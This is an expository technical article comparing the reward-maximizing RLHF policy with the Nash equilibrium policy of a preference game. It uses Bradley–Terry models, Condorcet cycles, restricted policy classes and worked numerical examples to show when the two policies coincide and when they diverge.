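# When the Nash policy of a preference game equals the reward-maximizing RLHF policy

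## What are the two policies being compared?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its outputs. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give any response a numerical score, and further training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes RLHF as one of several training stages that follow a model's initial training on large amounts of text.

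Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) starts from the same kind of comparison but doesn't use the score. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) proposed it as an alternative in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. The goal is a model whose responses raters prefer, at least half the time, to those of any other model. The aims of the two methods sound nearly the same, and under some assumptions they lead to the same model. We need exact definitions of both methods to identify those assumptions.

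### Policies and preferences

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response and draws one at random according to those probabilities. This distribution is the model's policy, written π, and π(y) is the probability of response y. A full policy contains one distribution for each prompt, but if each prompt's distribution can be chosen independently, both methods split into a separate problem for each prompt. It is then enough to consider a single prompt and a finite set of possible responses.

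Human preferences are represented by P(y ≻ y'), the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers y to y'. We assume that P is antisymmetric, meaning P(y ≻ y') + P(y' ≻ y) = 1. A tie counts as half a win for each response, so any response compared with itself scores 1/2.

A value such as P(y ≻ y') = 0.9 can arise in different ways. Nine in ten raters may firmly prefer y while the tenth firmly prefers y', or all of them may lean towards y and misjudge one time in ten. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that RLHF is usually interpreted in the second way, with disagreement as noise around a shared standard, and that this interpretation is doubtful wherever people's values really differ. Both policies depend on the raters only through P, so the comparison between them is the same under either interpretation.

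### The Bradley–Terry model and a running example

RLHF needs a single score per response, so it needs some rule connecting scores to preferences. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a reward r(y) and sets

P(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A reward difference of zero gives 1/2, and large positive differences give values near 1. Equivalently, the odds of preferring y to y' are exp(r(y) − r(y')), so the difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds. Because preferences depend only on these differences, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the preferences.

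Munos and colleagues use a small case that will serve throughout. There are three responses, with rewards r(y1) = 0, r(y2) = log 9 and r(y3) = log 2 (natural logarithms). The odds of y2 against y1 are then 9 to 1, those of y3 against y1 are 2 to 1, and those of y2 against y3 are 9 to 2. As probabilities:

| Probability that the row response wins | against y1 | against y2 | against y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
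| y1 (reward 0) | 1/2 | 1/10 | 1/3 |
| y2 (reward log 9) | 9/10 | 1/2 | 9/11 |
| y3 (reward log 2) | 2/3 | 2/11 | 1/2 |

The example also shows how much the model assumes. In principle, raters could have any preference probabilities for the three pairs of responses. But three rewards have only two independent differences, so once the comparisons with y1 are 9/10 and 2/3, the model requires 9/11 for y2 against y3.

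Developers don't know the rewards in advance, so they estimate them by maximum likelihood, choosing the r that makes the recorded choices most probable. This is equivalent to minimizing the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over the recorded comparisons. The resulting r is the fitted reward, which developers can compute whether or not the raters' preferences follow the model.

### The RLHF policy

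Given a reward, the obvious thing to do is to maximize it. RLHF usually does something more cautious, and subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy μ, which is normally the model as it stood before preference training. The measure of movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π, μ) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/μ(y)),

with the sum running over all responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. It grows large when π puts substantial probability on responses that μ makes rare, and it is infinite if π ever produces something μ never would. For scale: if μ spreads its probability evenly over three responses and π always gives the same one, the divergence is log 3, about 1.10.

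The RLHF policy is the π that maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − τ KL(π, μ),

where the penalty weight τ > 0 sets the price of departing from μ. A large τ holds the policy close to the reference and a small one lets it chase reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard reasons for paying this price: a reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it learned from, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still include the penalty as of 2026. (Notation varies. Rafailov and colleagues write β for τ, while in Halpern and colleagues β stands for 1/τ.)

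This maximization has an exact solution, which earlier work already knew and which Rafailov and colleagues derive in full. Define a candidate policy

π_r(y) = μ(y) exp(r(y)/τ) / Z, with Z = Σ μ(y) exp(r(y)/τ),

where Z is just the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = τ log(π_r(y)/μ(y)) + τ log Z. Now put this expression for r into J. The μ(y) terms cancel, and what remains is

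J(π) = τ log Z − τ KL(π, π_r).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π = π_r. So the maximizer is unique, and it is

π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(r(y)/τ),

where ∝ means "equal up to the factor that makes the probabilities sum to 1".

In the running example, let μ give each response probability 1/3. With τ = 1, the weights are 1, 9 and 2, so the RLHF policy is (1/12, 9/12, 2/12). Halving τ to 1/2 squares these weights to 1, 81 and 4, which puts about 94% on y2. Doubling τ from 1 to 2 instead takes the square roots of the original weights, which puts about 55% on y2. As τ goes to zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward response among those μ can produce, and as τ grows without limit, the policy approaches μ.

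The RLHF policy depends on the reference as much as on the reward. Suppose instead that μ gives y1 probability 0.90 and the other two 0.05 each. With τ = 1, the RLHF policy is then roughly (0.62, 0.31, 0.07). The worst response is still the most likely, although training has raised y2 the most, from 0.05 to 0.31. The log-ratio to the reference, log(π(y)/μ(y)), measures this change. By the closed form, it equals r(y)/τ minus the constant log Z, so the log-ratios rank responses exactly as the reward does for any μ, even when the probabilities do not.

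Under Bradley–Terry the closed form can do without rewards altogether. Since exp(r(y) − r(y')) is the odds of preferring y to y', dividing π(y) by π(y') gives

π(y)/π(y') = (μ(y)/μ(y')) · (P(y ≻ y')/P(y' ≻ y))^(1/τ).

RLHF takes the reference policy's odds between two responses and multiplies them by the raters' odds, raised to the power 1/τ.

### The preference game

NLHF extends the preference from single responses to whole policies. Draw y from π and y' from π', independently, and ask a random rater to choose. The probability that π's response wins is

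P(π ≻ π') = Σ Σ π(y) π'(y') P(y ≻ y').

When the first policy always gives the same response y, this becomes the win probability P(y ≻ π'). In the running example, y1 wins about 31% of the time, y2 about 74% and y3 about 45% against a policy that picks each of the three responses with equal probability.

Munos and colleagues treat this as a game. One player picks π and receives P(π ≻ π'); the other picks π' and receives P(π' ≻ π). By antisymmetry the two payoffs always add up to 1, so one player's gain is the other's loss, and the players have the same options and the same prospects. A Nash equilibrium of a game is a choice for each player such that neither can do better by changing only their own. The Nash policy is one that both players can use in equilibrium, and it solves

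max over π of min over π' of P(π ≻ π').

In words, it is the policy with the best result against its worst opponent.

That result, v, cannot exceed 1/2, because the opponent can always copy π, and any policy wins exactly half the time against itself. It also cannot be less than 1/2. Antisymmetry means that the lowest payoff to which the second player can hold the first is 1 − v. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, this payoff equals v in any finite game of this kind, so v = 1 − v, and v = 1/2. A Nash policy therefore always exists, and no policy beats it more than half the time.

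A policy π is a Nash policy exactly when P(y ≻ π) ≤ 1/2 for every response y. Checking single responses is enough because a rival policy's payoff is an average over the responses it might give. There can be more than one Nash policy, and if raters are indifferent between all the responses, every policy is one.

The solution is older than its use on language models. Rafailov and colleagues note that in research on dueling bandits, a family of learning problems in which the feedback consists of comparisons, a policy that wins at least half the time in expectation against any other is called a von Neumann winner. In social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, the same object is known as a maximal lottery, with voters in place of raters and candidates in place of responses. Munos and colleagues added the proposal to train language models towards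 this solution, along with algorithms for doing so. They stress that their objective uses the preferences directly, with no reward in between, and that the opponent is not fixed in advance.

### Condorcet winners and cycles

A set of preferences has an obvious best response when one response is preferred to each of the others with probability above 1/2. In social choice theory, this response is called a Condorcet winner. In the running example, y2 is the Condorcet winner because it beats y1 with probability 9/10 and y3 with probability 9/11.

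There may be no such response, even when every rater is consistent. Munos and colleagues give a version of the three-voter paradox in which three equally likely raters rank responses A, B and C, from best to worst, as A B C, B C A and C A B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. This is a Condorcet cycle. No rewards can reproduce it under Bradley–Terry, because they would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A).

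The game still has a solution here, which is the policy that picks each of the three responses with equal probability. It passes the test above because each response wins against it with probability (1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3 = 1/2. A policy that always gives the same response loses two times in three to one of the others, so the game has to include policies that mix responses.

Policies can also form a cycle when the responses do not. In another example from Munos and colleagues, the responses are the numbers 1 to 9, and the larger number always wins. One policy draws evenly from 2, 4 and 9, a second from 1, 6 and 8, and a third from 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. A Bradley–Terry model with widely spaced rewards can approximate these preferences arbitrarily closely, so policies can form a cycle even under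 a model that rules out cycles among responses.

### What it means for them to coincide

The RLHF objective includes a penalty, but the preference game as described does not, so comparing their policies directly tells us little. For any τ above zero, the RLHF policy gives some probability to every response that μ can produce, while a Nash policy may put all its probability on one response. A fair comparison either leaves the penalty out of both, so that RLHF maximizes expected reward, or includes it in both, so that each player's objective also has a penalty of τ times the KL divergence from μ. The equilibrium policy of the game with the penalty is the regularized Nash policy. The answer without a penalty may not hold with one.

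It also matters which reward RLHF maximizes. Halpern and colleagues call the Bradley–Terry model correctly specified when the raters' preferences have the form σ(r(y) − r(y')). There is then a true reward, and the fitted reward recovers it up to a constant, given enough comparisons covering enough pairs. Otherwise, only the fitted reward exists, and it only approximates the preferences. The question is then whether the policy that maximizes it matches the Nash policy of the game, which is defined by the preferences themselves.

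The definitions above allow any probability distribution over the responses, but a real network with limited capacity may not be able to represent all of them. Munos and colleagues use the running example to show that such limits can matter. If the only available policies are those that give y1 exactly twice the probability of y2, the policy with the highest expected reward never produces y3, while the policy that no other available policy beats always produces y3. In this example, the preferences follow Bradley–Terry exactly and neither side has a penalty.

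## Why do the two coincide under Bradley–Terry when there is no penalty?

If the raters' preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and no two responses tie, one response has the highest reward, and both methods lead to the policy that always gives it. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves this as the penalty weight τ tends to zero, and shows that the highest-reward response is also the Condorcet winner. In the running example, that response is y2, with reward log 9.

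### The proof

Let y\* be the highest-reward response. Without a penalty, the RLHF objective is the average reward Σ π(y) r(y). This average cannot exceed r(y\*), and it equals r(y\*) only if π always gives y\*.

The game half starts from the fact that y\* wins every comparison. For any other response y, the difference r(y\*) − r(y) is positive, so P(y\* ≻ y) = σ(r(y\*) − r(y)) is above 1/2. Now let π be any Nash policy. No response wins more than half the time against a Nash policy, and this includes y\*, so P(y\* ≻ π) ≤ 1/2. Written out, that win probability is

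P(y\* ≻ π) = π(y\*) · 1/2 + Σ π(y) P(y\* ≻ y), with the sum running over all y other than y\*.

The probability that y\* beats a response drawn from π is an average of 1/2 and of numbers larger than 1/2. It stays at 1/2 only if the larger numbers have no weight, so π(y\*) = 1. Since a Nash policy always exists, the policy that always chooses y\* must be the only one.

In the running example, the policy (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) gives the best response, y2, nine times in ten. A policy that always gives y2 still beats it, winning with probability 0.05 · 9/10 + 0.90 · 1/2 + 0.05 · 9/11, or about 0.536.

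Liu and colleagues use a symmetry argument to rule out another equilibrium in which the two players use different policies. Either player can get 1/2 by copying the other, so in equilibrium both get exactly 1/2. No policy then gets more than 1/2 against either player's policy, so each player's policy is a Nash policy. There is only one Nash policy, so both players must be using it.

So far τ has been exactly zero. For RLHF, the closed form already shows what happens as τ shrinks: the policy concentrates on y\*, provided that μ gives y\* some probability. The game behaves in the same way, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose both players pay the penalty and both use π in equilibrium. By staying with π, a player gets 1/2 minus a penalty, which is at most 1/2. By switching to the policy that always gives y\*, the player would get P(y\* ≻ π) − τ log(1/μ(y\*)). In equilibrium the switch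 cannot pay, so

P(y\* ≻ π) ≤ 1/2 + τ log(1/μ(y\*)).

As τ goes to zero, the right-hand side falls to 1/2, which forces all of π's probability onto y\*. In the running example, with a uniform μ and τ = 0.01, the bound means π puts at least 96% of its probability on y2.

Under Bradley–Terry, y\* has a stronger property than the proof needs. Because σ is increasing, y\* has a higher win probability against every opponent than any other response does. Liu and colleagues call such a response dominant. In the table of the running example, the row for y2 has the largest entry in each column. Without a penalty, a developer who fixed any opponent in advance and maximized the win probability against it would therefore also end up with y2.

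### Ties at the top

If the reward of y3 is raised from log 2 to log 9, it ties with y2. Each of them then beats y1 nine times in ten, and they beat each other equally often. There is no longer a Condorcet winner or a unique best policy, but the same policies are still best under both methods.

Let T be the set of responses that share the highest reward. Without a penalty, a policy maximizes expected reward exactly when it gives only responses in T. The same is true of Nash policies, so the two sets of solutions are identical. Any response t in T wins half the time against members of T and more than half the time against every other response. If a policy π gives any response outside T, then P(t ≻ π) is above 1/2 and π is not a Nash policy. Conversely, if π gives only responses in T, no response wins more than half the time against π, because none has a better than even chance against a member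 of T. So π is a Nash policy.

The methods can still return different members of that set. With a small penalty, the RLHF policy keeps the reference policy's odds between responses of equal reward. If μ is (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), the RLHF policy tends to (0, 3/4, 1/4) as τ goes to zero. An algorithm that solves the game without a penalty may return any other split between y2 and y3, and the raters have no preference among these splits.

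*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) defines a weak Condorcet winner as a candidate that loses to no other. Under Bradley–Terry, the weak Condorcet winners are the members of T, and the Nash policies are their mixtures. Under general preferences, a Nash policy need not be a mixture of weak Condorcet winners. For example, if we extend the three-response cycle from the previous section with a response D that ties with A, B and C, then D is the only weak Condorcet winner. But the even mixture of A, B and C is also a Nash policy, because A, B, C and D each win exactly half the time against it.

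### Any reward with the right order will do

The game half of the proof uses Bradley–Terry only once, to show that y\* wins every comparison. This step doesn't depend on the logistic function. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) mentions the coincidence as a known fact for preferences of the form σ(r(y) − r(y')) with a more general σ, under a condition on the environment that will matter below. But the proof requires only that r(y) > r(y') exactly when a majority prefers y to y'.

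Suppose y2 beats y1 with probability 0.6, y2 beats y3 with probability 0.6, and y3 beats y1 with probability 0.95. These preferences are far from Bradley–Terry. Since y2 beats y1 at odds of 1.5 to 1 and y3 beats y1 at odds of 19 to 1, the model would require y3 to beat y2 at odds of almost 13 to 1, but y3 loses to y2. The majority preferences still have a consistent order of y2, then y3, then y1, which rewards of 3, 2 and 1 reproduce. The policy that maximizes this reward and the Nash policy both always give y2. But y2 is no longer dominant, because y3 does much better than y2 against an opponent that always gives y1.

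Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, such a reward exists exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. A cycle rules out such a reward because following the rewards around it would make some reward greater than itself. If there are no cycles and finitely many responses, we can construct the reward. We start from any response and move to one that beats it, then to one that beats that, and so on. This walk has to stop, and it can stop only at a response that beats all the others. We give that response the highest reward, remove it, and repeat with the rest.

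It is enough to check for cycles among three responses at a time, because Liu and colleagues show that whenever there is a cycle, there is also a cycle of three. If the shortest cycle had more than three members, its last member would either beat the second or lose to it. If the last beat the second, leaving out the first would give a shorter cycle, which is impossible. So the second would beat the last, and since the last beats the first and the first beats the second, these three would form a cycle.

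Ties complicate the equivalence. If half of the raters rank the responses y1, y2, y3 from best to worst and the other half rank them y3, y1, y2, then everyone prefers y1 to y2, while y3 ties with both. There is no cycle, but a reward that gave tied responses equal values would need both r(y1) = r(y3) = r(y2) and r(y1) > r(y2). Liu and colleagues avoid this contradiction by requiring r(y) > r(y') when a majority prefers y to y' and requiring nothing for ties. Maximizing such a reward still gives a Nash policy, because no response beats the top one, but it may miss other Nash policies. With rewards of 2, 1 and 3 for y1, y2 and y3, it gives only y3, while every mixture of y1 and y3 is a Nash policy.

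The two policies coincide if the reward ranks all the responses correctly, but they can also coincide when it doesn't. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in which y4 beats y1, y2 and y3 with probabilities 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51, and the other three form a cycle. No reward can reproduce all six majority preferences, but maximizing any reward that ranks y4 first leads to the Nash policy, which always gives y4. Halpern and colleagues state the general result that when there is a strict Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery is unique and puts all its probability on that response. Liu and colleagues also prove the converse, that without ties a policy giving a single response can be an equilibrium only if that response is the Condorcet winner. So if the reward has a single highest response and no comparisons tie, the two methods agree exactly when that response is the Condorcet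 winner, and no such reward can make them agree if there isn't one.

Even when a suitable reward exists, developers may not find it by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to comparisons. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that the fitted reward is known to rank responses by their Borda score, which is their average win probability against the others when all pairs are compared equally often. In the three-response example above, that average is 0.675 for y3 and 0.6 for y2, so the fitted reward would rank y3 first even though y2 beats it.

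### When some policies are unavailable

The proof also relies on a player being able to switch to the policy that always gives y\*. The restricted version of the running example, in which every available policy must give y1 exactly twice the probability of y2, removes that option. The only remaining choice is the probability q of giving y3, so the available policies are

π_q = (2(1 − q)/3, (1 − q)/3, q), with q between 0 and 1.

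The expected reward is (1 − q)(log 9)/3 + q log 2, or about 0.732(1 − q) + 0.693q. It is highest at q = 0, so the reward maximizer is (2/3, 1/3, 0). Against that policy, y3 alone wins with probability

2/3 · 2/3 + 1/3 · 2/11 = 50/99,

which is just above 1/2. Munos and colleagues stop at this comparison, but the same arithmetic settles the whole restricted game. For any two available policies,

P(π_q ≻ π_q') = 1/2 + (q − q')/198.

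A policy beats any other that gives y3 less often, so the only equilibrium is q = 1. Maximizing reward leads to the opposite end of the available range.

The two methods disagree because one averages rewards and the other averages win probabilities. Compared with y3, y2's reward is about 1.50 higher and y1's is about 0.69 lower. With weights of 1/3 on y2 and 2/3 on y1, the advantage slightly outweighs the disadvantage. But σ flattens out as differences grow, so win probability depends less than expected reward on how much better a response is, and more on how often it is better. Relative to an even chance, y2 gains about 0.318 against y3 and y1 loses about 0.167, so with the same weights the loss is slightly larger.

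This also explains why Wang, Liu and Jin require that actions not have random outcomes for the two to coincide. They study general reinforcement learning problems, where outcomes can be random. For example, an agent might have two actions, one leading to y1 with probability 2/3 and to y2 otherwise, and the other always leading to y3. Its policies produce exactly the restricted set above. A language model writing a response meets the condition, because each word it chooses is simply added to the text.

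Here, the order of the rewards is also no longer enough to determine which policy maximizes reward, because their spacing matters too. Rewards of 0, 2 and 1 have the same order as 0, log 9 and log 2, but they give (2/3, 1/3, 0) an expected reward of 2/3 against 1 for y3, so the reward maximizer would switch to y3. The spacing depends on the function that connects rewards to preferences. Wang and colleagues prove that if this function is unknown, it can be impossible to identify the optimal policy from preferences.

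For language models, restrictions more realistically arise because one set of parameters has to handle every prompt. Suppose a small model can learn only one style for all prompts. A plain style has reward log 2 on every prompt, while an elaborate style has reward 0 on two thirds of them and log 9 on the rest. By the same arithmetic as before, the elaborate style has the higher expected reward, but raters choose the plain style 50 times in 99. A larger model could be plain on the first group of prompts and elaborate on the second, which would be best by both standards.

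The margin in this example is tiny, but it can be larger. Suppose the plain style were better by 3 units of reward on two thirds of the prompts and worse by 10 on the rest. Its average reward would be lower by 4/3, but it would win about 64% of comparisons.

The two policies can still coincide when parameters are limited. If the restricted set includes the policy that gives the best response to every prompt, the original proof still holds, because that policy has the highest reward and beats every other. The theorem does not cover whether a real network comes close enough to this, which depends on the network's capacity and on the prompts.

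A restriction can also leave the game without any equilibrium. The minimax theorem applies when players can mix their policies freely, but a network may be unable to represent the average of two distributions that it can represent individually. *Symmetric (Optimistic) Natural Policy Gradient for Multi-agent Learning with Parameter Convergence* (2022) raises this problem for games where players' policies are built from a limited set of features, and adds a condition on the features to avoid it. According to *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (2020), the way neural networks learn intrinsically breaks the usual conditions for an equilibrium.

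The earlier example with the numbers 1 to 9 shows how this can happen under preferences very close to Bradley–Terry. If the only available policies are the three that beat each other in a cycle, each loses to one of the others, so there is no equilibrium unless the players can mix them. Reward maximization still has a solution. If the rewards are evenly spaced, all three policies are solutions, because the numbers each policy draws from add up to 15, so the policies have the same expected reward.

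A penalty in training may come close to restricting even a network that can represent every policy. Munos and colleagues describe a two-step version of their example, in which the policy first chooses how often to give y3 and then divides the remaining probability between y1 and y2. If the second step has a strong KL penalty toward a reference that gives y1 twice the probability of y2, the policies worth considering all lie close to the restricted set.

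## What happens when preferences do not follow Bradley–Terry?

When raters' preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, RLHF without a penalty still gives only the response with the highest fitted reward. To compare this with the Nash policy, we need to know which response that is.

### What the fitted reward measures

Suppose developers choose the two responses in each comparison by drawing them independently from a sampling distribution s, so that s(y) is the share of sampled responses that are y. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood chooses the r that maximizes

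L(r) = Σ Σ s(y) s(y') P(y ≻ y') log σ(r(y) − r(y')).

Consider a small increase in the reward of one response z. When z meets y, it wins with probability P(z ≻ y), and the increase then raises the log-likelihood at the rate 1 − σ(r(z) − r(y)). Otherwise z loses, and the increase lowers the log-likelihood at the rate σ(r(z) − r(y)). On average the effect is P(z ≻ y) − σ(r(z) − r(y)), which is the real win probability minus the one that the rewards imply. At the maximum, these differences have to average out to zero over the responses that z meets, so

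Σ s(y) P(z ≻ y) = Σ s(y) σ(r(z) − r(y)).

The left-hand side is P(z ≻ s), the probability that z beats a response drawn from the sampling distribution s. Munos and colleagues prove in their Proposition 2 that the fitted model reproduces this probability for every sampled response z. The model can still get every individual pair wrong, as long as each response's errors average to zero over opponents drawn from s.

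The ranking follows from the same equation. Its right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(z) for every z, so one response has a higher fitted reward than another exactly when it has a higher win probability against s. The data don't constrain the reward of a response that never appears in them. The argument also assumes that each response's reward can vary freely, which may not hold for a network with limited capacity.

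If s is uniform, this is the ranking by Borda score from the previous section, known in social choice theory as the Borda count. The average here also includes z against itself, which adds the same amount for every response and so doesn't affect the order. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the equivalence for raters who differ in ways that are not in the reward model's input. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) restates their theorem, and Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, give another proof.

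The likelihood has no maximum when, for example, every rater prefers one response to all the others, because raising that response's reward always improves the fit. Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid this with a small penalty on squared rewards. Under uniform sampling, the penalty only adds another increasing function of r(z) to the right-hand side, so the ranking stays the same.

### How the data affect the reward

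When preferences do follow Bradley–Terry, the true reward satisfies the equation for every s, because each difference in the equation is zero. Sampling then affects how much data developers need, but not which reward they eventually find.

When preferences do not follow Bradley–Terry, the fitted reward depends on s, the distribution from which the compared responses are drawn. According to Theorem 2 of Munos and colleagues, if the fit gives the wrong probability for some pair y and y', then another distribution over the same responses leads to a different value of r(y) − r(y'). Their proof only shows that the reward difference between y and some response changes, but the full claim is also true. If a new distribution splits almost all its weight equally between y and y', nearly every comparison between different responses is between these two. The new fit must then reproduce P(y ≻ y') almost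 exactly, which the old fit did not, so r(y) − r(y') changes.

NLHF replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes both responses as input and predicts which one raters will choose. For every pair that occurs, the best prediction is P(y ≻ y'), no matter how often the pair occurs. With limited data or capacity, predictions for rare pairs may still be worse, but the estimation target no longer depends on s.

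The choice of pairs can matter even more when developers don't draw the two responses independently. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) considers raters whose majority preferences form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the data contain only the pairs A–B and B–C, the fitted reward ranks A first. With odds of 2 to 1 in each comparison, the fit implies that raters prefer A to C at odds of 4 to 1, but they actually prefer C to A at 2 to 1. Leaving out A–B instead puts B first, and leaving out B–C puts C first.

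### Five raters and a third response

The two methods can disagree even when preferences contain no cycle. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two raters rank three responses y1, y2, y3 from best to worst, and three raters rank them y3, y1, y2. A majority of three prefers y3 to each of the others, so y3 is the Condorcet winner and the Nash policy always gives it. But y1 has the best average rank, at 1.6 against 1.8 for y3 and 2.6 for y2, so it has the highest fitted reward under uniform sampling.

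Solving the equations numerically gives rewards of about 1.55 for y1, 0 for y2 and 1.24 for y3.

| Comparison | Share of raters | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| y1 over y2 | 1 | 0.82 |
| y1 over y3 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| y3 over y2 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

The fitted probabilities are all wrong, and the one for y1 against y3 is on the wrong side of 1/2, even though y1's two win probabilities add up to 1.4 in both columns. A Bradley–Terry model can't represent a response that always beats y2 but usually loses to y3 when y3 beats y2 only 60% of the time. In the fit, y1's success against y2 raises its predicted probability of beating y3.

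How much this matters depends on how often y2 appears. Write s1, s2 and s3 for the shares of the three responses among those sampled. Then

P(y1 ≻ s) = 0.5 s1 + s2 + 0.4 s3,

P(y3 ≻ s) = 0.6 s1 + 0.6 s2 + 0.5 s3.

Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.4 s2 − 0.1(s1 + s3). Since the shares add up to 1, this equals 0.5 s2 − 0.1, so the fitted reward puts y1 first if y2 makes up more than 20% of the sampled responses and y3 first if it makes up less. At exactly 20%, y1 and y3 tie. Whenever all three appear in the data, y2 comes last, because y3 does better than y2 against every opponent, and y1 does better than y2 against y1 and y2 and equally well against y3.

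Whether RLHF selects y1 or y3 therefore depends on y2, which every rater considers worse than y1. If developers draw the comparisons from the reference policy, the result depends on how often that policy produces y2. The Nash policy is y3 regardless of how often y2 appears.

A rule is Condorcet consistent if it selects the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. Liu and colleagues use the five raters to prove that RLHF is not Condorcet consistent (Proposition 3.11), while the Nash policy without a penalty is. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) attributes RLHF's failure to the "Borda-like" way it combines preferences.

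y3 is not obviously the better choice. Two of the five raters put it last, while all five put y1 first or second, so someone looking for a compromise might prefer y1. The dependence on s2 is harder to defend, because the raters' opinions are the same on both sides of the 20% threshold.

The fitted reward can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first, but it can't rank it last. The average of P(y ≻ s), weighted by s, is always 1/2, because a response drawn from s beats another drawn from s half the time on average. A Condorcet winner is above this average unless s contains nothing else. Sampling the winner often enough always puts it first, because every other response beats it less than half the time. In the five-rater example, sampling y3 more than 80% of the time is enough, because that leaves less than 20% for y2.

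*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites work by Xiao and colleagues (2025) showing that RLHF is Condorcet consistent if a single rater labels each comparison. With one label per pair, every recorded preference is 0 or 1. A response that wins all its recorded comparisons then has the highest Borda score, because every other response has lost at least once. But that response may not be the majority's choice. If we draw a rater independently for each of the three pairs in the example, y1 wins both its comparisons with probability 0.40, y3 wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.36, and the labels form a cycle with probability 0.24.

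The same paper reports that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) reweight the Bradley–Terry loss so that the fitted ranking agrees with the majority preferences whenever such a ranking exists. With five raters, weights could help because giving less weight to comparisons that involve y2 has much the same effect as sampling y2 less often. The resulting reward differs from the usual fitted one, but a developer can still train a policy on it in the usual way.

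### Four kinds of preferences

Liu and colleagues divide preferences without ties into four scenarios and compare the two methods as the KL penalty vanishes.

| Raters' preferences | Nash policy | RLHF policy |
|---|---|---|
| Follow Bradley–Terry | the Condorcet winner | the Condorcet winner |
| No cycle, but not Bradley–Terry | the Condorcet winner | highest fitted reward, possibly a different response |
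| A cycle, but also a Condorcet winner | the Condorcet winner | highest fitted reward, possibly a different response |
| No Condorcet winner | a mixture of at least three responses | highest fitted reward, normally a single response |

The five raters belong in the second row. A reward of 3 for y3, 2 for y1 and 1 for y2 reproduces their majority preferences, but maximum likelihood doesn't necessarily find a reward with this order. In the third row, no reward reproduces all the majority preferences, but the Nash policy still gives the Condorcet winner and RLHF still selects by win probability against s.

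The policies differ most in the last row, which Liu and colleagues show is the typical case under some models of how raters form rankings. Without a Condorcet winner, a Nash policy must mix at least three responses. If it mixed only two, the one that beats the other would win more than half the time against the mixture.

RLHF may even choose a response that the Nash policy never gives. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 2/3. Each of them also beats D and E with probability 0.51, and D always beats E. The Nash policy is an even mixture of A, B and C. But D's average win probability against the other four responses is about 0.62, while A, B and C each have about 0.51. With uniform sampling, RLHF selects D, even though D loses to A, B and C. Liu and colleagues prove that if every response in one group beats every response outside it, the Nash policy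 only gives responses from that group.

### A cycle whose balance shifts

Munos and colleagues use three types of rater to show how the methods respond to small changes in the rater population. Raters of each type have one firm preference and are indifferent between the other pairs. Type 1 prefers y2 to y1, type 2 prefers y1 to y3, and type 3 prefers y3 to y2. Their shares of the population are 1/3 − ε, 1/3 + ε/2 and 1/3 + ε/2.

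An indifferent rater counts as half a vote for each response, so the population's preferences are

P(y2 ≻ y1) = 2/3 − ε/2, P(y1 ≻ y3) = 2/3 + ε/4 and P(y3 ≻ y2) = 2/3 + ε/4.

For small ε these form a cycle. In a three-response cycle, the Nash policy gives each response a probability proportional to the margin by which one of the other two beats the other, with the margin measured from 1/2. The margins are 1/6 + ε/4 between y2 and y3, 1/6 + ε/4 between y1 and y3, and 1/6 − ε/2 between y1 and y2. They add up to 1/2, so doubling them gives the Nash policy

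(1/3 + ε/2, 1/3 + ε/2, 1/3 − ε).

The Nash policy changes smoothly with ε. With uniform sampling, the fitted reward ranks the responses by their total win probability against the other two, which is 1 + 3ε/4 for y1, 1 − 3ε/4 for y2 and 1 for y3. RLHF therefore puts all its probability on y2 when ε is negative and on y1 when ε is positive. Changing ε from −0.01 to 0.01 changes each probability in the Nash policy by at most 0.02, but it moves all of RLHF's probability from y2 to y1.

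The jump occurs at ε = 0 because the Nash policy there is uniform and so matches the sampling distribution. When a Nash policy gives every response some probability, each response wins exactly half the time against it. If developers sample from such a policy, the fitted rewards are all equal and RLHF favors no response. If the sampling shares are instead 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, the Nash policy for ε = 1/30, the jump moves to ε = 1/30.

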